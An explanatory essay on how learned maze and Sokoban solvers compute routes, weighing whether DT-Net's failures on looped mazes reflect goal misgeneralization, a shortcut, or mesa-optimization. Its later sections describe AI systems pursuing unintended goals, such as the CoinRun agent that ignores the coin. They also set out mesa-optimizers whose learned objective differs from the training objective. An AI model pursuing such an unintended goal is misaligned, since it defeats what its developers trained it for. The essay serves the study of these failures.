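Knowing which weights extend a path also helped the researchers fix a failure. On levels much larger than those in training, path values fade after 10 to 15 squares, and the network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15×15. Multiplying the weights that update the latent state by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25. According to the main text, a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level, but according to the appendix, the factor that worked was 1.2, and a run at 1.4 got stuck in a loop.

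The account is incomplete. Twenty-one channels are unlabeled, and the researchers can't explain how the network switches between boxes or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. They trained four more networks and found path channels and extension weights in all of them, and competition between directions in most. They didn't repeat the backtracking tests on these networks. Even so, the account is based on weights and interventions, unlike the account of DT-Net.

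### Growing a path versus erasing the rest

| | Dead-end filling | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Every open cell marked | Short pieces beside boxes and targets |
| What grows | Nothing | Paths, from both ends |
| What disappears | Every blind corridor | Paths that hit an obstacle or lose to a rival |
| Information in each cell | Open or closed | A positive or negative strength for each direction, now and later |
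| Two routes of equal length | Keeps both | Keeps one |

The network's backtracking resembles dead-end filling because the network erases a path from the blocked end back to a junction. But it backtracks only where it has started building a path, while dead-end filling closes every dead-end corridor in the maze.

The Sokoban network can choose between two routes by which one connects first, without measuring their lengths. This usually favors the shorter path, because its pieces meet sooner. To check this, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the latent state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network wrongly chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

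Dead-end filling would be of little use in Sokoban. An open room has no dead ends, because even a corner square has two open neighbours, so filling would leave the room unchanged. The network also has to output a move, and marking the useful squares would not determine which way to push.

### Neural cellular automata

The best evidence of pruning outside DT-Net and CRAM comes from a neural cellular automaton with 10,000 weights. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained it on the kind of 9×9 perfect mazes used for DT-Net, and it solved every 201×201 maze in their test. Each cell holds 16 numbers, takes input only from the 3×3 block around it, and has an 80% chance of updating at each iteration.

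In snapshots of these networks, activity spreads along many corridors at once. Waves then run back along the dead-end corridors and erase them until only the route is left. This second phase looks like dead-end filling. The textbook rule has no spreading phase because it starts with every open cell marked.

The design forces some of this behaviour. Wall cells keep fixed values in all 16 channels, so signals can't pass through them and any method the network learned would have to work along the corridors. DT-Net has no such restriction. The input also marks the start and goal with the same symbol, which favours methods that treat both ends alike, such as dead-end filling, over flooding from the start and then tracing back from the goal.

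Etcheverry and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as seemingly exact. They infer the procedure from the snapshots and the accuracy on perfect mazes, not from an analysis of weights. Comparing final outputs on mazes with loops, as Knutson and colleagues did for DT-Net, would be a stronger test. If the automaton's second phase is dead-end filling, it should leave the loops in place.

A damage experiment adds a little support. After 6,000 iterations on a 201×201 maze, the researchers set the cells in several circular patches to zero. In this version of the network, cells with confident predictions updated half as often. Ten iterations later, activity was concentrated in the damaged patches and at the end of a front still moving back along an unresolved corridor, as expected if the network prunes corridors from their far ends.

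The network repaired the damage, but it had been trained on similar damage and on sudden swaps of one maze for another. Its recovery is therefore weaker evidence about the procedure than recovery in a network without such training would be. Pausing updates to confident cells halved the number of cell updates needed to repair the damage and solve the maze, but reduced the number of iterations by only 6%.

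Etcheverry and colleagues also trained a larger automaton on Maze-Hard, where most mazes offer several routes. In one example, the parts of the route with no alternative settled within 15 iterations. The network then found a valid route that was too long, replaced it with a shorter one, and ended with a shortest route. Dead-end filling can't choose the shorter of two valid routes. But a single sequence of pictures doesn't show what the cells compare when they switch routes.

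In a typical maze, the automaton completed its answer before a flood from the goal could have reached the start. On the mazes that both it and the looped model TRM solved, the automaton reached its final answer after 42 iterations on average, although every route in the benchmark is at least 110 cells long. A signal moves at most one square per iteration, so even if it cut every corner diagonally, it would need about 55 iterations to cover such a route, unless it found a shortcut where two passages touch at a corner. The automaton must therefore determine much of the route from nearby information.

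Another cellular automaton seems to work differently. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* describes a connected path that spreads from the start to the goal, and doesn't mention erasing dead ends. Its evidence is a set of pictures and a high score, which don't establish the rule the cells follow.

### Looped models that see the whole maze

TRM uses attention, which lets every cell read from every other cell in a single step. On the mazes both models solved, TRM reached its final answer after an average of 3.3 prediction steps, each consisting of several internal updates. In the example Etcheverry and colleagues show, it reaches the route in two steps. No path visibly grows or shrinks, so the intermediate outputs, which were useful for understanding DT-Net, show almost nothing about how TRM finds the route.

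Some designs give researchers even less to observe. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a model that first proposes an answer and then iterates to a fixed point. During training, the proposal moves so close to the fixed point that the model needs hardly any iterations. Whatever procedure the model uses to solve a maze therefore runs mostly before the loop begins.

Research on the internal dynamics of looped models has mostly studied where runs end. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds several fixed points in HRM's latent space, some of which correspond to wrong answers. A run stays at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one nearest its initial state. This can explain why a run stops at a wrong answer, but not how the model computes whether a corridor belongs to the route.

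Huang and colleagues tracked how the distance between successive states varied with prediction error. They also found that trying more initial states helps only once each run is long enough to settle. Both measures work the same way for Sudoku and mazes, so they cannot show whether a network solves mazes by dead-end filling, flooding or some other procedure. The models' high scores cannot show this either.

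### What influences the procedure a network learns

The clearest pattern is that systems trained on problems with several routes have some way to choose between them. The Sokoban network lets paths compete, the extended CRAM points each cell towards the goal, and the larger cellular automaton replaces long routes with shorter ones. DT-Net, CRAM with 18 weights and the small automaton were all trained on mazes with a single route, where erasing dead ends is enough. But training on single-route mazes does not guarantee that a network will learn this method. IT-Net was trained only on perfect mazes, yet it sometimes chose one side of a loop.

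The training signal also affects what a network learns, but targets that show only the finished route don't determine the algorithm. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) used breadth-first search to compute targets of this kind, which don't show the search itself. The Sokoban network's rewards depend on its moves, which explains why it stores directions. The rewards also penalise every step, yet the network doesn't compare the lengths of its paths.

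When several routes are equally short, the target also determines which one counts as correct. The larger automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues matched more targets generated by breadth-first search than by A*, another method for finding shortest paths. Only the network trained on breadth-first search was also trained on rotated and reflected mazes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the targets.

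A network with room to store distances can use procedures that need them, but it doesn't necessarily do so. CRAM needed an extra number per cell to handle loops. DT-Net has far more room than that but still appears to fill dead ends, and the Sokoban network has 96 channels but relies on which path connects first.

These systems differ in task, design and training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* includes two tasks that could help. One is to find the shortest route between two given cells, and the other is to find a maze's diameter, the longest of all its shortest routes, with no start or goal marked. In the diameter task, dead-end filling alone would erase a perfect maze completely, but a network could still find the diameter by pruning if it also recorded the round in which each cell closed, because those rounds show how deep each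 branch is. Comparing the rules that one design learns for each task would test whether the need to store distances affects what it learns, while its capacity to store them stays the same.

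## What the failure on loops says about the learned goal

In a perfect maze, the shortest route, the longest route, any route, and the cells left after erasing dead ends are all the same set of cells. People would describe finding these as different tasks, but the correct answer is the same for all of them on every maze in DT-Net's training set. Two rules that give the same answer on every training maze also have the same loss, so the training answers give no reason to prefer one. Training on more perfect mazes, even every possible 9×9 one, would not change this.

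When the training data fit more than one rule equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns. This is called inductive bias, and it means all the assumptions a model brings with it, such as its architecture. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to go by position, and when the shapes moved to other corners it did no better than guessing. They note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this particular mistake.

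The designers of the maze task also never had to choose between finding any route and finding the shortest one, because a maze without loops has only one route. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the labelled cells the "optimal path". Knutson and colleagues call them the "unique path", but accept only routes of minimal length as correct. In a maze with loops, the two tasks can have different answers. When IT-Net drew a valid route that was longer than necessary, it succeeded at finding a route but failed at finding the shortest. DT-Net's answers fail at both, so its errors don't come from choosing a different valid route.

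### The case for goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal under conditions that differ from training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralization, where a system becomes incompetent in the new conditions.

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

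DT-Net's failures on loops look similar. The network still erases the blind corridors and keeps the routes, and its wrong answers match those of another rule almost every time. On this basis, Knutson and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that goal misgeneralization may be the cause. In the abstract, they state more firmly that the results show networks of this kind are not immune to it. They don't say what the unintended goal is or which definition of goal misgeneralization they use, and whether the failures qualify depends on the definition.

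The broadest definition is in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which does not require a system to have any internal goal. It sets three conditions:

- The system does badly at the intended task in the new setting.
- It still has the capability to do that task there.
- Its behaviour fits some other goal.

DT-Net clearly meets the first condition. It also meets the third, because one can describe the residue without mentioning any procedure, as the largest set of open cells that contains the start and goal but no dead ends.

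The second condition is untested. A system counts as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little further training, compared with learning it from scratch. The retraining by Knutson and colleagues doesn't test this, because their networks started from scratch. One test would be to train DT-Net and an untrained copy on the same few hundred mazes with loops and see whether DT-Net learns to handle them much sooner.

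Langosco and colleagues use a stricter definition. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour τ in the new setting. One treats the system as an agent maximising some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

In simulations of a small grid world, a system that kept going to the goal's old position had a computed 99.99% probability of being an agent. The probability was 7% for a system that had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere.

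This comparison does not favour explaining DT-Net's behaviour by a goal. Dead-end filling is a very short mechanical rule, so the device explanation predicts the outputs at least as well as any goal does, unless one assumes in advance that such rules are unlikely. DT-Net also takes no actions. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly means understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to what the environment rewards. Langosco and colleagues warn that capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, the method used to train DT-Net, in which a network learns from labelled answers.

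### The case for a shortcut

On the opposing reading, DT-Net has no goal, only a learned rule that worked on every training maze and fails when the mazes change. Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts. Shortcuts work on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fail on other kinds. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when the cow is on a beach.

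Dead-end filling is an unusual shortcut, though, because it leaves exactly the right route in every perfect maze, whatever its size. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass they stand on relies on a cue that is often but not always present. The rule DT-Net learned works on mazes larger than those in its training data but fails on mazes with loops, which were also absent from that data. Whether it counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which mazes the network was supposed to solve. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and Knutson and colleagues list the choice of reasonable test mazes among the limitations of their work.

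A closer comparison may be binary search, which finds a word in an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving the list. On an unsorted list, it makes systematic errors. We would attribute them to someone using the algorithm where its conditions do not hold, not to the algorithm having a different goal.

Under the broad definition, the two readings can both be correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* includes among its examples image classifiers that rely on misleading correlations, so a shortcut can also be goal misgeneralization. It is still disputed whether attributing a goal to DT-Net helps predict anything about it that the rule alone does not.

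### What the evidence favours

On mazes with loops, the network's output matches the result of dead-end filling. This rules out a general breakdown, but it doesn't show whether the network learned a goal or a rule. A network with the goal of keeping everything outside the dead ends would always produce the same output as one that just erases dead ends.

Both readings predict the lack of improvement after 30 iterations, so it doesn't decide between them either. Both also imply that a better dead-end filler would be no better at loops. DT-Net is the better filler, and it loses accuracy on loops almost exactly as PI-Net does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a worse case, in which a planner has a biased measure of success. Better predictions of its actions' effects could then make it more effective at reaching the wrong result.

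DT-Net's failures on open starts favour the shortcut reading. On a perfect maze, the route and the residue are identical, however many open neighbours the start has. A network that competently pursued either one should succeed from any start, but DT-Net often fails from open ones, and no one has found another goal that fits its wrong answers. These errors look like capability failures, caused by a rule that relies on some feature of the training pictures. DT-Net could still have misgeneralized its goal on loops, because one system can have both problems. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents also sometimes died or got stuck, and the researchers counted those cases separately.

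In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomisation reduced it further. Adding a few loops to the training mazes also raised the maze networks' average accuracy, but the retrained networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and their wrong answers no longer followed a recognisable rule.

Training on loops produced a network that was less skilled at handling mazes than the original DT-Net. If the original had a skill and a separate goal that directed it, this training should have improved the goal and kept the skill intact. A likely reason it didn't is that erasing dead ends was both the network's skill and the only thing resembling a goal, so there was no separate skill to redirect once erasing dead ends was no longer enough. The comparison with CoinRun is loose, since that experiment did not test the agents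 on larger levels and the two tasks have little in common.

DT-Net's failure on loops seems better explained by a method that is correct only for mazes without loops than by a misdirected goal. The broad definition may still apply, depending on how quickly DT-Net could learn to handle loops.

The label makes little difference to the remedy, which is to include training examples on which the rules give different answers. How those examples are scored also matters. At p = 0.001, dead-end filling would still solve 98.4% of the 9×9 training mazes, so training that tolerates an average error rate of 2% could end with the network still using dead-end filling.

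*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning. Regret is the gap between a system's score in an environment and the best possible score there. The paper shows that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case expected regret. Dead-end filling has the largest possible regret on every maze with a loop, so it would fail a worst-case standard however rare the loops were. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random environments, though they did not always reach the worst-case optimum. No scoring method would help if the training environments included no loops.

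### Is dead-end filling a search?

A system can pursue the wrong goal in the behavioural sense without containing anything that searches or optimizes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Its objective may differ from that of the base optimizer that produced it, which here is gradient descent.

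This definition classifies a system by how it works rather than by what it achieves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not optimize for that result, although the person who designed the cap did.

The FAR AI researcher who inferred dead-end filling from the network's intermediate outputs was looking for mesa-optimizers in networks that plan. The researcher concluded that the maze network is technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two cells marked in the picture. But its range of goals is so narrow that it reveals little about more capable optimizers.

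The fact that a network accepts any pair of endpoints is weak evidence that it is optimizing. A sorting program accepts any list, and few people would say it has a new objective each time. In dead-end filling, the start and goal are cells that the rule never closes. If a perfect maze had two goals, the rule would leave a forked path joining the start to both, without eliminating either branch, because nothing in it represents a route.

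A better argument for calling dead-end filling a search is that it halves the number of remaining options each time it closes a cell. The options are the sets of open cells that include both the start and the goal, and a 9×9 perfect maze, which has 49 open cells, has 2⁴⁷ of them. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power by counting such halvings. Many programs that everyone calls search also save time by ruling out large groups of options without examining each one.

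A process can narrow down the options without being an optimizer. A table that listed the answer to every maze would narrow 2⁴⁷ sets down to one just as well, without searching. Dead-end filling closes a cell because it has too few open neighbours. It never compares or scores routes, and it closes cells without estimating how good the resulting answer will be.

CRAM, the model with 18 weights, complicates this objection. It can be described as a local optimizer, because it closes a cell only if doing so lowers its energy, which is an explicit objective. But in its simplest version, checking whether the energy would fall amounts to the same neighbour count that dead-end filling uses, so the same computation can also be described as a fixed rule. The energy is still a poor candidate for a goal, because the correct route does not have the lowest energy and CRAM finds it only by starting with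 every open cell on.

The Sokoban network comes closer to the definition of an optimizer because paths compete within it, but no one has found a score in it for how good a whole plan is.

If DT-Net fills dead ends, it is probably not a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. Its outputs can't show whether it is one, because the definition concerns its internal workings, which no one has traced. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no general, precise definition of an optimizer, and that it is unclear whether a system needs search to behave as though it had a coherent objective.

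Dead-end filling is also a counterexample to one of their arguments. They imagine training a model on a single long maze, with a strong preference for short programs. A general method for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn, so training might produce a mesa-optimizer that solves all mazes. But dead-end filling is also short, and it solves every perfect maze without scoring any routes, so a preference for short, general programs doesn't have to produce an optimizer.

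A second argument concerns the variety of problems. Suppose that training can apply P bits of optimization power, spread over N different problems. Producing a model that applies x bits of its own to each problem costs f(x). Each problem then receives a total of

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks, and a model that does its own optimization becomes the better choice. There are more than half a billion possible 9×9 mazes, so the formula seems to favour a mesa-optimizer strongly. But Hubinger and colleagues assume that every problem needs a completely different policy, which isn't true of perfect mazes. Although their routes differ, the same local rule finds all of them, so training has to find that rule only once.

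### The simplest rule that fits

Knutson and colleagues ask whether networks like DT-Net learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. They don't test the idea or say what they mean by simple. For a convolutional network, dead-end filling is certainly simple to write down. Take a picture with one pixel per cell. Let a be 1 if a cell is still open, let e be 1 if it is the start or goal, and let n be the number of its open neighbours. One round of filling is then

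z = n + 2e + 4a − 5,

new a = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

A dead end has z = 0, so it closes. A corridor cell has z = 1 and a start cell with one open neighbour has z = 2, so both stay open. A closed cell never has z above −1, so it stays closed. One 3×3 table, a weight for the endpoints and two constants are enough to implement this rule.

The outward spread of a flood is just as easy to write, but finding the route also requires tracing back, which needs a second rule and more memory.

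The gap is smaller when measured by number of weights. CRAM needed only 11 more weights to handle loops, and DT-Net has hundreds of thousands of weights, so DT-Net's size did not force it to use the simpler method.

"Simple" could mean fast as well as short. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short programs to make mesa-optimizers more likely and a preference for fast ones to make them less likely. DT-Net's training involved both pressures, because reusing one block of weights keeps the program short and the network had at most 30 iterations to finish.

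Another possible explanation is that dead-end filling is easy for gradient descent to reach. Hubinger and colleagues point out that because training changes the weights in small steps, it tends to find algorithms whose unfinished versions already score well. A network that can erase only the last few cells of each blind corridor gets more pixels right than one that erases nothing, whereas learning to flood the maze without tracing the route back gains almost no accuracy. This may be a better explanation of DT-Net's method than the length of the finished program, although no one has tracked which partial rules appear during training.

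Several results count against the idea that the networks learn the shortest rule:

- Networks of DT-Net's design recover from a swapped latent state, which the one-bit rule above cannot do. The self-correcting version is longer.
- Protecting the start however many neighbours it has takes a single weight, the 2 in front of e. DT-Net's failures on open starts suggest that it learned something less tidy.
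- IT-Net, trained only on perfect mazes, sometimes chose one side of a loop. If one rule were simplest for every network, IT-Net should have kept the whole loop, as DT-Net does.

Each network may learn whatever rule is simplest for its own design and training method. But simplicity can explain the result only if we can measure it without relying on which rule the network learned.

Training time could provide a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what DT-Net learned from perfect mazes. Researchers could train groups of DT-Net copies on the same mazes with loops, each with only one shortest route, and give each group different labels. One group would learn to output the residue left by dead-end filling, another every cell that lies on at least one route, and another the shortest route. If the residue took far fewer updates to learn, dead-end filling would be simpler for this design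 by that measure. If the shortest route were just as quick to learn as the residue, simplicity would not explain why DT-Net keeps the loops.
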